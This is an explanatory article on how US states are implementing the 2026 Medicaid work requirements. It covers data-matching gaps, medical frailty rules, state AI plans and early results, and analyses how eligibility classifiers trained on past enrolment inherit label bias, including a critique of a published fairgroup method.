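Congress left much of the detail to CMS, which published it on June 1, 2026, as an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect without the usual prior public comment. By then, states had been designing their systems for months, partly by guessing what the rule would contain.

The rule narrowed the exemption for medical frailty and limited when a state can rely on a person's own statement. During 2027, a state without reliable data may accept a person's statement that they comply or are exempt. From 2028, it may accept such a statement about frailty only once per enrolment period, according to *CMS Issues IFC on Medicaid Work Requirements* by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers. Results from 2027 may therefore look better than those from later years. When a state can't confirm that someone meets the requirement, it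 must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply, according to The Washington Times (2026).

On November 13, seven weeks before the start date, CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless" period through June 30, 2027. A state that takes it still checks whether people meet the work requirement, but doesn't refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it. States have until December 11 to choose. California and Connecticut were among the first, according to *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026). Vermont had joined by December 2, according to *Vermont delays enforcement of federal Medicaid work requirements* (Gieger, 2026). Wisconsin's governor ordered the same a day later.

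The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* points out that people will still receive questions and notices about the work rules during the delay, and that most states have no time to rewrite the notices. Someone who reads that they must work 80 hours may give up on applying, even though the state would have enrolled them. The Center wants Congress to repeal the requirement.

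### Looking for work in the records

The check starts with income, because states already have the data. Of the states Tolbert and colleagues surveyed, 31 planned to use income data from SNAP or Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main cash welfare programme. Twenty-five planned to use quarterly wage records, and 25 planned to use the Work Number, a commercial payroll database owned by Equifax. If the system finds at least $580 in income for the month being checked, the person has complied and doesn't need to do anything.

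A wage record that is adequate for the income test can still be inadequate for the work test, because the work test applies to particular months. Quarterly wage records give one total for three months. A total of $1,800 could mean $600 in each month, which meets the work test in all three, or $1,800 in January and nothing in February or March. The newest quarter may also end before the month the state has to check. In the survey, officials were still asking whether they could average income over several months or use older data.

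When Dana, the warehouse packer and delivery driver in the earlier example, applied in June, the wage records overstated her income because they showed her winter job. Suppose she has to renew in December. The newest wage records then cover the summer, when she had no employer, so they show no earnings for her. She clears about $1,400 a month from deliveries, more than twice the $580 she needs, but a system that searches only wage and payroll data finds no sign that she works.

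Other data could help Dana. If she gets SNAP, her SNAP case file may list her delivery income. Seven states planned to connect directly to self-employed people's gig platforms or bank accounts, with their consent. Elsewhere, she will probably have to report her earnings herself.

If the system finds no qualifying income, it looks for other activities and for exemptions. Some of these can be found by simply matching records. A birth date in the case file can show that an enrollee has a young child, and ten states planned to look up students in the National Student Clearinghouse, which holds college enrolment records. Eleven planned to use benefit letters from the Department of Veterans Affairs, and ten planned to use prison data. To check for health exemptions, states use Medicaid claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send for treatment.

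Officials in the survey's focus groups estimated that data matching could verify compliance or exemption for 60% to 80% of current enrollees subject to the work rules. If that held for all 18.5 million, between 3.7 million and 7.4 million people would still have to provide proof themselves. The officials said they had little information on this group.

### Facts that leave no record

| What the person must prove | Where a state might find it | What the records miss |
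|---|---|---|
| Paid work for an employer | Wage and payroll data | The most recent months; cash jobs |
| Gig work or self-employment | SNAP and tax data; platform or bank data, with consent | Most people in states without such connections |
| Volunteering | TANF records of community service, in a few states | Nearly all other volunteering |
| Care for a disabled relative | Rarely recorded | Most unpaid care |
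| Serious illness | Medicaid claims | New applicants; illness that nobody has diagnosed |

Such gaps are hard to fix with better software, as volunteering shows. Only seven states planned to use TANF's community service records, and officials doubted that they could get data on most other volunteering. Some were designing forms for people to fill in. A church that runs a soup kitchen may never have recorded who served and for how long, so someone has to start recording hours before the state can check them.

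Care within a family also has to be defined before a computer can apply a rule about it. The officials wondered whether grandparents who mind their grandchildren five days a week, or people who help an elderly parent part-time, would count. They also didn't know whether the state would have to verify the care, the disability of the person receiving it, or both.

New applicants are worse off than people already enrolled, because the state has no history for them. Some exemptions also take time to document. Tribal offices, for example, can be slow to supply proof of membership.

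### Medical frailty

The law treats people as medically frail if they are blind or disabled, have a substance use disorder or a disabling mental disorder, have certain physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities, or have a "serious or complex" medical condition. Before the June rule, most states hoped to automate much of the work of identifying them. Thirty-two planned to search Medicaid claims, and ten of these had chosen or were choosing the codes to look for. Doctors' bills carry codes for diagnoses and treatments, which a program can quickly check against a list. A code for a serious illness would then exempt the patient without any form.

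The rule prevents states from relying on the code alone. States must still list conditions, but according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, they may not exempt everyone who has one. They must evaluate whether the person's overall health allows them to meet the work requirement. The condition must "significantly impair" paid and volunteer work, in the wording that Stanford Health Policy quotes.

Two enrollees with rheumatoid arthritis may have the same diagnosis code in their claims, even if one responds well to medication and is between jobs while the other can't grip a cup on bad mornings. A computer search of those codes can't distinguish them. Treatment codes help a little, since frequent hospital stays suggest severe illness, but some very sick people rarely see a doctor, often because they have had no insurance.

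Claims data cover only people whose care Medicaid has already paid for, whichever codes a state chooses. New applicants have no claims, and officials expected that many new enrollees would still have none at their first six-month renewal. A man with untreated depression who applies for Medicaid to see a psychiatrist has no diagnosis to show. If his state asks for a doctor's confirmation, he must pay for an appointment himself before he can get Medicaid.

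Most states anticipated this problem. In the survey, 29 wanted to accept a person's own statement when no data were available, and 30 planned a process for getting confirmation from a doctor. The federal rule allows states to accept such statements in 2027. At the next renewal, however, the state must verify frailty from records or, failing that, require documents, according to *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* by NASDDDS, the association of state disability directors. By then, a person who has found a doctor may have a claims history, but anyone who hasn't will have to document an illness that no doctor has recorded.

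Families USA (2026), a consumer health advocacy group that opposes these parts of the rule, cites an estimate by the consultancy Manatt that CMS's choices will cause at least 1.8 million more people to lose Medicaid each year than a plain reading of the statute would. The estimate rests on assumptions about how states and enrollees will behave, but it suggests that much of the coming loss of coverage depends on regulators' choices about proof, which better data matching can only partly offset.

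### What states use AI for

Six of the surveyed states planned to use AI for the work rules: Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Separately, 15 states were already using AI somewhere in eligibility work, and some states may be in both groups.

Five of the six states planned to use AI to process documents and improve data matching. Four wanted it to support eligibility staff, and three to automate more work behind the scenes. In three states, AI would deal directly with clients, probably to help them find and upload documents. Two states would have AI search claims for codes that suggest frailty. An ordinary programmed rule can compare codes with a fixed list, so AI would add more where the evidence is in free text, such as a doctor's notes.

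A model doesn't make the final decision in any of these uses, but each use can affect it. A chatbot that wrongly tells a student that part-time courses don't count could persuade her not to apply, and the state's records would never show an error. Code for America's chief executive, Amanda Renteria, said in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that states should try such tools in small counties first and watch for sudden drops in eligibility. Such trials would more easily catch a model that misreads payslips than a chatbot that discourages people from applying, because people who never apply don't appear in the eligibility figures.

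In a 2026 JAMA Health Forum article, Mello and Nagireddy argue that states should introduce AI gradually, starting with the simplest tasks. Algorithms are well suited to looking up a county's unemployment rate or checking whether someone has Medicare, because the facts are objective and the data reliable. AI can also combine several imperfect sources under rules set in advance. Using it to judge frailty is riskier, because frailty depends on how an illness affects each person's ability to work.

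They see the greatest benefit in automatic approvals, which would free staff for harder cases. An automatic approval spares the person any paperwork, while an automatic refusal can take away their insurance. A system that automates only approvals can still do harm indirectly, because everyone it doesn't approve goes to a caseworker or gets a request for documents. If the model misses certain kinds of eligible people more often, they get more of these requests.

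When a model gives a probability, the state has to choose how sure is sure enough. Let *q* be the estimated probability that a person qualifies, *a* the harm of refusing someone who does and *b* the harm of approving someone who doesn't. Approval causes less expected harm when

*q* × *a* > (1 − *q*) × *b*, which is the same as *q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful approval, the state should approve anyone whose probability of being exempt is above 20%. If a wrongful approval is four times as bad, the cut-off is 80%. A woman whose records give her a 60% chance of being exempt would be approved under the first cut-off and refused under the second, even though the model and data are the same.

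Mello and Nagireddy expect states to weigh wrongful disenrolment, which leaves the enrollee without a doctor, against enforcement under federal fraud rules, which holds the state responsible for improper payments. A state that considers only the harm to itself will therefore tend to set the cut-off too high. Officials in Tolbert and colleagues' focus groups said new penalties for payment errors might make them more cautious about which data to accept. The hold harmless period eases that pressure for a few months, because participating states won't face penalties for work-rule errors made during it.

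### What the changes cost and how ready states are

Most of the work is going to the contractors that already run the eligibility systems. Thirty states told Tolbert and colleagues they would use existing vendors, and Deloitte is the vendor in 16 of them. Choosing a new company usually takes longer than the law allows. Officials also worried that many new products were untested. One state doubted that the vendors' tools would supply data on gig workers, homeless people and the medically frail, the groups it expected to struggle with most.

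*States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) reports from state documents that agencies will spend millions on the changes and expect to save considerably more by removing people from benefits. The federal government pays most of the cost of the systems. Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026) reports that states had already committed tens of millions of dollars to contractors when the June rule forced some of them to start again. CMS has offered $200 million in grants, and technology vendors have pledged more than $600 million in free and discounted services.

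In the state survey, 29 states said they had too little time to connect new data sources, and money can't make up for that. KFF's *Challenges with Implementing Work Requirements* notes that states using one system for both Medicaid and SNAP must also program SNAP's own new rules into it.

The agencies were falling behind even before the new checks began. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* found that in the median state, 7.0% of renewals due were unfinished at month's end in early 2026, up from 4.3% in the spring of 2025 but still below the 18% in the third quarter of 2023, during the unwinding. The share of applicants who waited more than 30 days rose to 21.9%. In 13 states, more than one caller in five hung up before reaching anyone, which is worrying because people whom the data miss often need to call next.

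### Arkansas, Georgia and Nebraska

Arkansas was the first state to take Medicaid away from people for not reporting work. From June 2018 it required enrollees in their thirties and forties to report 80 hours a month, at first only through a website. Those who missed three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal court stopped the requirement in March 2019.

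Benjamin Sommers and colleagues published a study of Arkansas's work requirement in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019. They surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults by telephone and compared 30- to 49-year-olds in Arkansas with other age groups there and with adults in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, none of whom faced the requirement. The uninsured share of the Arkansas group rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018, and the comparison groups saw no such rise. Employment didn't increase significantly. More than 95% of those subject to the requirement already met it or should have been exempt, and about a third hadn't heard of it.

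The 95% figure is self-reported and covers everyone subject to the rule. The share who complied may have been lower among those who actually lost coverage. Even so, refusal to work is unlikely to be the main reason for losses on this scale. The case also provides little evidence about automatic checks, since people whom the state's data didn't clear had to log on every month. Under the 2025 law, most states will ask only at application and renewal.

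Georgia, which never adopted the full expansion, applies its work requirement to new coverage. Since July 2023 its Pathways programme has offered Medicaid to adults with incomes up to the poverty level if they document 80 hours of activity a month. After a year, a little over 4,000 people had enrolled, compared with the 25,000 the state had expected. By the spring of 2025 the programme had spent roughly twice as much on administration as on medical care, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Some of the administrative money went on building the system, which would be a smaller share of spending in a larger programme. Georgia's low enrollment also can't show how many existing enrollees would lose coverage elsewhere, because people in Pathways didn't have Medicaid before they joined.

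The first results under the 2025 law come from Nebraska, which applied the rules to new applicants from May 1, 2026, and to existing enrollees from July 1. Montana planned to follow in July and Iowa in December, while Arkansas planned to start checking in July without removing anyone until January. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 Nebraskans who lost coverage or failed to get it in the first few months. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92% hadn't provided information the state asked for. The state turned away another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason", which could include more paperwork failures.

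These numbers don't show how many of the 1,090 were legally eligible. Some may have been out of work with no exemption and seen no point in replying. Others may have been like the cancer patient in Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), who learned that he had lost coverage. Finding out would take a follow-up survey like the one Sommers and colleagues carried out in Arkansas.

The Nebraska data are more informative about people who kept their coverage. Of 2,449 people renewed because of their activities, 97% met the $580 income test. The state may have confirmed some of these incomes from payslips, but the figure is consistent with income being by far the easiest activity to prove. Almost none of the group were volunteers or students. Of everyone who kept coverage, 61% were exempt, mostly as parents or medically frail people.

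National forecasts vary widely. CMS expects 2.3 million fewer people in Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million fewer in later years. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects losses of between 4.9 million and 10.1 million in 2028. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the work rules will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. This is a narrower measure, since some people who leave Medicaid find other cover. All these totals include both people whom the law excludes and people who qualify but can't prove it.

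### The case for work rules and for automating them

Supporters argue that work is good for the people required to do it. CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) cites research linking steady employment to better physical and mental health, and presents work and volunteering as a way out of isolation and dependency. It also notes that SNAP and TANF have long had work requirements. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, has said that able-bodied people on Medicaid spend an average of 6.1 hours a day watching television or "just hanging out".

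The health research gives this argument limited support because, as CMS acknowledges, healthier people are also more likely to work. The benefits would also come only if the rules led more people to work, and the Arkansas study found no sign of that after six months. A supporter could reply that six months is too short to judge, or that a requirement people understood better might have had more effect. CMS itself concludes that awareness, clear rules and easy reporting affect how many people comply.

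Some people also support work rules on grounds of fairness, whether or not the rules raise employment. They think adults who can work should do so in return for public help. Evidence of wrongful exclusion doesn't refute this view, but anyone who holds it has reason to want accurate checks, since a system that drops a working waiter over a missing payslip punishes someone who did what was asked.

Automating the checks has support among people who disagree about the work rules. Dan Brillman, who runs Medicaid at CMS, says that people shouldn't have to track down paperwork if the data show they are working or excluded from the rules. *Closing the Health Policy Implementation Gap With Artificial Intelligence* (McGinty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rules as its example of a policy that AI could help agencies carry out. Critics of the rules also want states to use every record they can.

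The best recent evidence for automated checks comes from two states that cut back on them. In mid-2025 temporary federal permissions from the unwinding expired, and California and New Hampshire didn't continue most of them. In a single quarter, California's ex parte renewal rate fell from 78.0% to 35.7%, and its overall renewal rate fell from 90.8% to 69.2%. In New Hampshire the ex parte rate fell from 74.4% to 26.8% and the overall rate from 86.6% to 64.2%. Other changes may have contributed, but no other state's ex parte rate fell by more than ten percentage points in that quarter. It is unlikely that a fifth of enrollees in both states stopped qualifying within three months. New Hampshire is also one of the two states whose legislatures have ordered quarterly work checks.

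## What happens when a classifier learns from past enrolment

No agency is known to have decided Medicaid eligibility with a classifier trained on past enrolment. In the 2026 survey by Brooks and colleagues, no state used any learned model for that decision. But researchers have built such classifiers from census surveys that record who has Medicaid, and an agency could build one from a database of past cases. That classifier could agree with past enrolment nine times out of ten and still reject large numbers of people legally entitled to coverage.

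### What the label records

The classifier learns from records that list each person's features, such as age, job and income, along with a label: whether the person receives Medicaid. For a new applicant, it estimates the probability that someone with those features receives Medicaid.

A classifier trained on past enrolment predicts whether an applicant resembles people who enrolled, but the agency needs to know whether the applicant meets the legal requirements. People who receive Medicaid have usually met them, but they have also heard of the programme, applied, found the right documents and returned their renewal forms. An eligible person who failed at any of these steps is labelled "not enrolled", as is someone whose income is far too high to qualify. Need differs from both enrolment and legal eligibility, as some cases from earlier sections show.

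| Person | Needs help with medical costs | Legally eligible | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, childless adult in Texas with no income | Yes | No | No |
| Dana, if the state refuses her because she can't prove her warehouse job ended | Yes | Yes | No |
| Child in a family of three on $50,000 in a typical expansion state | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Adult who has found a well-paid job since the last renewal | Probably not | No | Yes |

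Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) call this label bias in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. The outcome that matters isn't observed directly, so the developer trains the model on a recorded stand-in that contains errors. Random errors do limited harm. If every eligible person had the same 75% chance of being enrolled, everyone's score would be too low by the same factor, and the agency could compensate by lowering the cut-off. The errors do serious harm when take-up differs between groups.

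Suppose 200 people are all legally eligible. Half have one steady employer, and 90 of these 100 receive Medicaid. The other half do gig work, and because their income is harder to document, only 60 of them receive it. If the features reveal what kind of work people do, a well-trained classifier scores the steady workers at 0.9 and the gig workers at 0.6. An agency that approves everyone with a score of at least 0.7 then accepts all the steady workers and rejects every gig worker, including the 60 who had Medicaid before.

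Checking the classifier against past enrolment would miss some of its wrong refusals. All 100 gig workers it refused were eligible, but the check would count only 60 of the refusals as wrong, those of workers who had Medicaid. It would count the other 40 as correct because those workers weren't enrolled.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, since it only confirms that 60% of eligible gig workers enrol. Retraining can make matters worse. If the agency uses the classifier for a year and then trains a new one on the results, take-up among gig workers in the new data is zero.

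Differences in take-up can also put people in the wrong order. Leaving aside people who receive Medicaid without being eligible, the score is roughly

*s* = *q* × *t*,

where *q* is the probability that the person is eligible and *t* is the take-up among eligible people like them. A gig worker who is 80% likely to be eligible scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A steady worker who is only 60% likely to be eligible scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and comes out ahead.

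### Fang, Jiang and Shen's Medicaid classifier

*Achieving Fairness in Determining Medicaid Eligibility through Fairgroup Construction* (Fang, Jiang and Shen, 2019), a four-page workshop paper, is an early attempt to deal with unfairness in such a classifier. It reports from census data that many poor households don't receive Medicaid, and that about 56% of the households that do are not in poverty. Fang, Jiang and Shen take both findings as signs that Medicaid often goes to the wrong people, and they set out to build a classifier that selects more people in poverty.

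They also write that machine learning already helps with Medicaid decisions, but they name no agency that uses it this way. The article they cite is about insurers looking for Medicare members who also qualify for Medicaid. The insurers are trying to reach people who are missing a benefit, and the state still decides who is eligible.

Their data come from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey and cover more than two million people. The label is whether a person receives Medicaid. The features include age, state, number of children, disability, type of employer, household income and poverty status.

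Fang and colleagues use the term "protected feature" for a feature that should have priority in the decision, whereas fairness researchers usually use it for something like race, which should not count against anyone. They chose household income and poverty status because these had the highest correlations with receiving Medicaid (0.398 and 0.175), and they ran separate experiments with each. In the income experiment, they treated households with incomes below $20,000 as the ones to protect.

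The single line ignores household size. In 2026, the poverty level is $15,960 for one person and $27,320 for a family of three, so a person with $19,000 is above it and a family of three with $21,000 is far below it. Yet the line protects the single person and leaves out the family. The correlations also don't reliably show which factors matter legally. The correlation for state is only 0.002, although a childless adult with no income can get Medicaid in California and usually can't in Texas. This is probably because a correlation coefficient needs numbers in a meaningful order, and states have none.

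Their method adjusts the decisions of an ordinary classifier in four steps.

1. It gives each feature a weight according to its correlation with the label, and uses the weighted features to measure how similar any two people are. The protected feature is left out of this comparison.
2. It sorts people into five clusters, so that each cluster holds people who are alike in the other features.
3. Within each cluster, it matches people in poverty with people who are not, in a ratio of four to one. Each matched set of five is a "fairgroup".
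4. It picks one member of each fairgroup at random and runs the classifier on that person. If the answer is yes, everyone in the fairgroup gets a yes.

The method handles refusals differently. A refusal doesn't automatically apply to the rest of the group because, for benefits, Fang and colleagues want to control the share of poor people among those approved. They don't explain how the others' cases are then decided, or what happens to people who can't be matched.

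Copying one member's approval to the rest of a fairgroup would be hard to defend in a real programme. If a fairgroup has four poor people and one person who earns too much, and the classifier approves one of the poor members, the person who earns too much gets Medicaid too. This is worse than the fault in state systems that decided renewals for whole households, because the people who share a decision here don't know each other. A caseworker could not explain the result to any of them by pointing to facts about their own case.

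The fairness measure behind the ratio is called balance. For a feature *A* that is either 0 or 1, such as being in poverty, the balance of a group is

Bal(*A*) = min(*n*₀ / *n*₁, *n*₁ / *n*₀),

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of people with each value. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same value, to 1, when the group is evenly split. A group counts as fair if its balance is at least some chosen minimum. With four poor people for each person who isn't poor, the balance is 1/4.

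This is an odd measure for a benefit for people with low incomes, because a group that is 20% poor has the same balance as one that is 80% poor. In the experiment, the balance also worsens as the share of poor people in the selected group rises. The ordinary classifier selects a group that is 67.4% poor, with a balance of 0.48. After the adjustment, the group is about 84% poor and its balance falls to 0.19, below even the matching target of 1/4. The method's real target is for 80% of approved people to be poor, and the balance formula adds little to that.

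### What the results show

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Outcome Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Social Decision Problems*, extended the work to a larger sample, to SNAP and to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The results below use poverty status as the protected feature. When household income is the protected feature instead, the logistic model for Medicaid ends at 84.3% in poverty and 89.5% accuracy.

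| Classifier | In poverty among those selected, before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, logistic regression | 67.4% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Medicaid, linear regression | 65.3% | 83.4% | 90.2% | 86.9% |
| Medicaid, support vector machine | 68.7% | 83.6% | 91.5% | 88.9% |
| Medicaid, random forest | 68.3% | 87.5% | 93.1% | 90.1% |
| SNAP, logistic regression | 38.8% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 88.5% |

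The method works as intended, since the share in poverty rises by 15 to 19 percentage points for Medicaid and by more than 40 for SNAP. Accuracy falls by about three or four points. The unadjusted logistic model and the random forest each have exactly the same accuracy for SNAP as for Medicaid, which would be a surprising coincidence in two different datasets.

The income limits for expansion adults and for children are above the poverty level, so a higher share in poverty isn't necessarily good news. The child in the family living on $50,000 is legally eligible, though the household's income is well above the poverty level. Fang and colleagues count such a household among the 56% they take as a sign of misallocation. Some of that 56% may have been ineligible, but the figure alone doesn't show how many.

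The paper's figures also suggest that the ordinary classifier already selected the poorest disproportionately. If 56% of recipient households are not in poverty, then 44% are, but 67.4% of the people the classifier selected were in poverty. The comparison is rough because one figure counts households and the other probably counts individuals, but the gap is wide. The classifier either missed many recipients above the poverty level or selected many poor people who had no Medicaid. Raising the share in poverty to 84% moves the selection even further from the actual mix of recipients.

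The share of approved people who are in poverty can rise without helping a single poor person. Suppose a system approves 700 people, 470 of them (67%) in poverty and the other 230 just above the poverty level but legally eligible. If the agency now refuses 140 of the 230, it approves 560 people, including the same 470 in poverty. The share rises to 84% only because 140 eligible people have lost their insurance.

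The accuracy figures are consistent with this reading. If the system screened 4,500 people and the 140 had Medicaid before, refusing them would lower accuracy by 3.1 points, the drop reported for the logistic model in the income experiment. To reach 84% without refusing anyone, the system would have to approve nearly 740 more poor people, more than doubling the number it selects.

Some of the lost accuracy could also come from correcting past exclusion. Accuracy here means agreement with past enrolment, so approving a poor person who was always eligible but never applied counts as an error. The published results don't show which effect was larger, because Fang and colleagues don't report how many people each version selected or how many eligible people it refused. The survey records income, household members and state, so a researcher could estimate who was legally eligible and test the classifiers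 against that. The estimate would be imperfect, mainly because Medicaid eligibility often depends on a single month's income and the survey covers a year.

Fang and colleagues believe that past enrolment sent Medicaid to the wrong people, yet they use past enrolment both to train the classifier and to evaluate it.

### Why income has to stay in

Machine learning can often reconstruct a sensitive feature from the others, so researchers have little faith in the common first approach of preventing discrimination by withholding that feature from the model (Tschantz, 2022, *What is Proxy Discrimination?*). For example, a postcode can stand in for race in a segregated city.

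The problem is more basic with income than with race, because income is the main part of the legal test for Medicaid and race is not part of it. Two cashiers of the same age might live alone in the same town, one earning $1,500 a month and the other $2,500. In an expansion state, only the first is eligible. A classifier without income data must give them the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them. If other features correlate with income, the classifier will use them as proxies. Poor people who don't fit the usual pattern, such as a graduate who has just lost a good job, would then be the most likely to be refused.

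Other features may be better left out. When the label is biased, adding a feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this happens when, among people who are alike in the other features, the added feature is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. It also happens when, among those same people, the feature is correlated with the label but unrelated to the true outcome. Developers often include every feature they have because they assume extra information can't hurt, which holds when the label is correct or its errors are random.

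In the example of the 200 eligible workers, type of work affects whether they enrolled but not whether they are eligible. If the classifier doesn't use type of work, it gives all of them the average score of 0.75. That is above the cut-off of 0.7, so the agency approves them all.

| | Average squared error against past enrolment | Average squared error against true eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| With type of work | 0.165 | 0.085 |
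| Without type of work | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

In practice the second column is missing, and a developer who sees only the first will keep the feature. Choosing features therefore takes knowledge of the programme. The eligibility law includes income, household size, pregnancy and disability, but not education or access to a car, which may nevertheless affect whether someone manages to apply. Even after a developer removes education and car access, the remaining features may reveal much of the same information.

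### Equal selection or equal exclusion

Much of this research uses two fairness measures. Demographic parity requires a system to select the same share of people from each group. Equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the *qualified* people from each group, which for benefits means that eligible people in every group are wrongly excluded at the same rate.

Approving poor people and others at equal rates makes no sense, since the programme exists to treat them differently. Equal approval rates also cause harm when other groups differ in income. For example, two counties might each have 1,000 applicants, with 400 eligible in the poorer county and 200 in the richer one. An agency that approves 300 in each would refuse at least 100 eligible people in the poorer county and approve at least 100 ineligible people in the richer one. If it instead refused 5% of eligible people in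 each, it would wrongly turn away 20 in the poorer county and 10 in the richer one.

Comparing exclusion rates also shows when the poverty share has risen only because the system refused more people just above the poverty level. Suppose 500 poor people and 250 of these near-poor people were eligible in that example. At first the system approves 470 of the poor and 230 of the near-poor, so the exclusion rates are 6% and 8%. After it refuses another 140 near-poor people, their exclusion rate rises to 64%, while the rate for the poor stays at 6%.

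Equal rates can still be bad, since a system that refuses 40% of eligible people in every group passes the test. The rates must also be measured against legal eligibility. A classifier that perfectly reproduced past enrolment for the 200 workers would appear to exclude nobody if past enrolment were the standard, even though under the law it would exclude 10% of the steady workers and 40% of the gig workers.

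An agency may want a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of eligibility in both counties, and also want equal error rates. No imperfect classifier can achieve both when the share of people who are eligible differs between the counties. Because Medicaid is an entitlement, there is a good case for giving priority to the wrongful exclusion rate.

### What the cut-off should be

The cut-off of 0.7 in the example was arbitrary, but every cut-off implies a judgement about how the harm of a wrongful refusal, *a*, compares with the harm of a wrongful approval, *b*. The rule from the discussion of work requirements is to approve anyone whose probability of being eligible, *q*, is above *b* / (*a* + *b*).

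The rule also shows how an agency's cut-off weighs the two errors. If the cut-off is 0.7, then *b* / (*a* + *b*) = 0.7, which gives *b* = 2.33 × *a*. The agency is treating a wrongful approval as more than twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, even if nobody there has discussed it, and few people would defend that ratio for an applicant who needs insulin.

A score trained on past enrolment needs a further correction because it estimates *q* × *t* rather than *q*, so its cut-off should be *t* × *b* / (*a* + *b*). If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful approval, the cut-off for eligibility is 0.2. The cut-off for the score is then 0.18 for steady workers, whose take-up is 90%, and 0.12 for gig workers, whose take-up is 60%. The agency can make this correction only if it has measured take-up in each group some other way.

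Medicaid agencies have a third choice, which is to ask for more information. Suppose a form reveals everyone who is ineligible, but a share *f* of the eligible people who get one lose coverage because they don't complete it. The expected harm of sending the form is then *q* × *f* × *a*, ignoring postage and staff time. Approving someone without a form causes less harm than sending one when

*q* > *b* / (*b* + *f* × *a*).

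With the same four-to-one weights, the cut-off for automatic approval is 83% if 5% of eligible people lose coverage because of the form, and about 63% if 15% do. If no eligible person completes the form, *f* is 1 and the formula becomes the one for outright refusal. So an agency with a confusing form and a jammed phone line should approve more people automatically than an agency whose forms are easy to return, even if both use the same classifier.

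### Census data on public coverage

Later researchers have mostly used survey records of public health coverage to compare fairness methods, rather than to run a benefit programme. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard dataset for this, ACSPublicCoverage, to replace an older dataset, drawn from a 1994 survey, that had appeared in more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness.

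The dataset comes from the American Community Survey and contains people under 65 with personal incomes below $30,000. The task is to predict from 19 features whether a person has public health insurance. The national version for 2018 holds about 1.14 million people. Predicting "no" for everyone would be right 70.2% of the time. Logistic regression reaches 75.6%, and a method that combines many small decision trees reaches 78.5%.

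These figures help interpret the 92.6% that Fang and colleagues reported. Their sample doesn't seem to have been limited to people with low incomes, and it is easy to predict that a well-paid engineer has no Medicaid. They don't report what share of the people in their data had Medicaid, so we can't tell how much better their classifier did than a program that refuses everybody. Prediction is much harder among low-income people, whose eligibility is actually in question.

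Part of the difficulty is that ACSPublicCoverage includes personal income but not household income, household size or the ratio of income to the poverty level. A surgeon's husband who stays at home with the children has almost no personal income, and neither does a married man whose wife has just lost her job. Only the second family is likely to qualify for Medicaid, but the two men can look nearly identical in the data. The survey does record the poverty ratio, and Ding and colleagues include it in another of their datasets, on commuting times. The label, public insurance, is also broader than Medicaid because it includes veterans' health care and Medicare for disabled people under 65.

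All of this is acceptable in a benchmark. Ding and colleagues say they are studying fairness methods, which they distinguish from research on inequality itself. But good performance on their data is not evidence that a classifier could decide Medicaid cases.

"Retiring Adult" reports that when models were trained in one state and tested in others, both accuracy and fairness changed unpredictably. This matters for any agency considering buying a model developed elsewhere. The paper's main illustration uses income prediction, but there is reason to expect the same with Medicaid, because the law differs from state to state. A classifier trained on enrolment in New York would tend to approve a childless adult with no income, while one trained in Texas would tend to refuse the same person even in New York, where the law grants coverage.

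Newer studies still use the dataset. *ABCFair* (2024), which compares methods for reducing bias, reports its main results on it and treats sex, age and race as the sensitive features. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses the Californian records. In both, the models still predict whether someone has public coverage. A method could detect covered people equally well in every racial group and miss every eligible person who never enrolled, because refusing those people counts as correct.

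### Health costs as a label for health

The best evidence of what a biased label does in practice comes from a related field. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study in Science by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program is meant to find the patients with the most complex health needs, but its label is how much each patient's care will cost in the coming year.

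Cost depends on whether people get the care they need as well as on how sick they are. It seems a sensible choice because sicker people generally need more care and insurers have exact records of what that care cost. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Possible reasons include distrust of doctors, discrimination, trouble getting to appointments, and jobs or child care that leave no time for them.

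The program therefore scored Black patients too low for their state of health. At the cutoff for automatically putting patients forward for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated a selection in which equally sick patients had equal chances, the Black share of those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program didn't use race as a feature, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so checking them against actual costs would have shown almost nothing wrong.

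Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data with different labels. Of the patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted every outcome reasonably well, so it was hard to tell from their accuracy how much the choice of label mattered.

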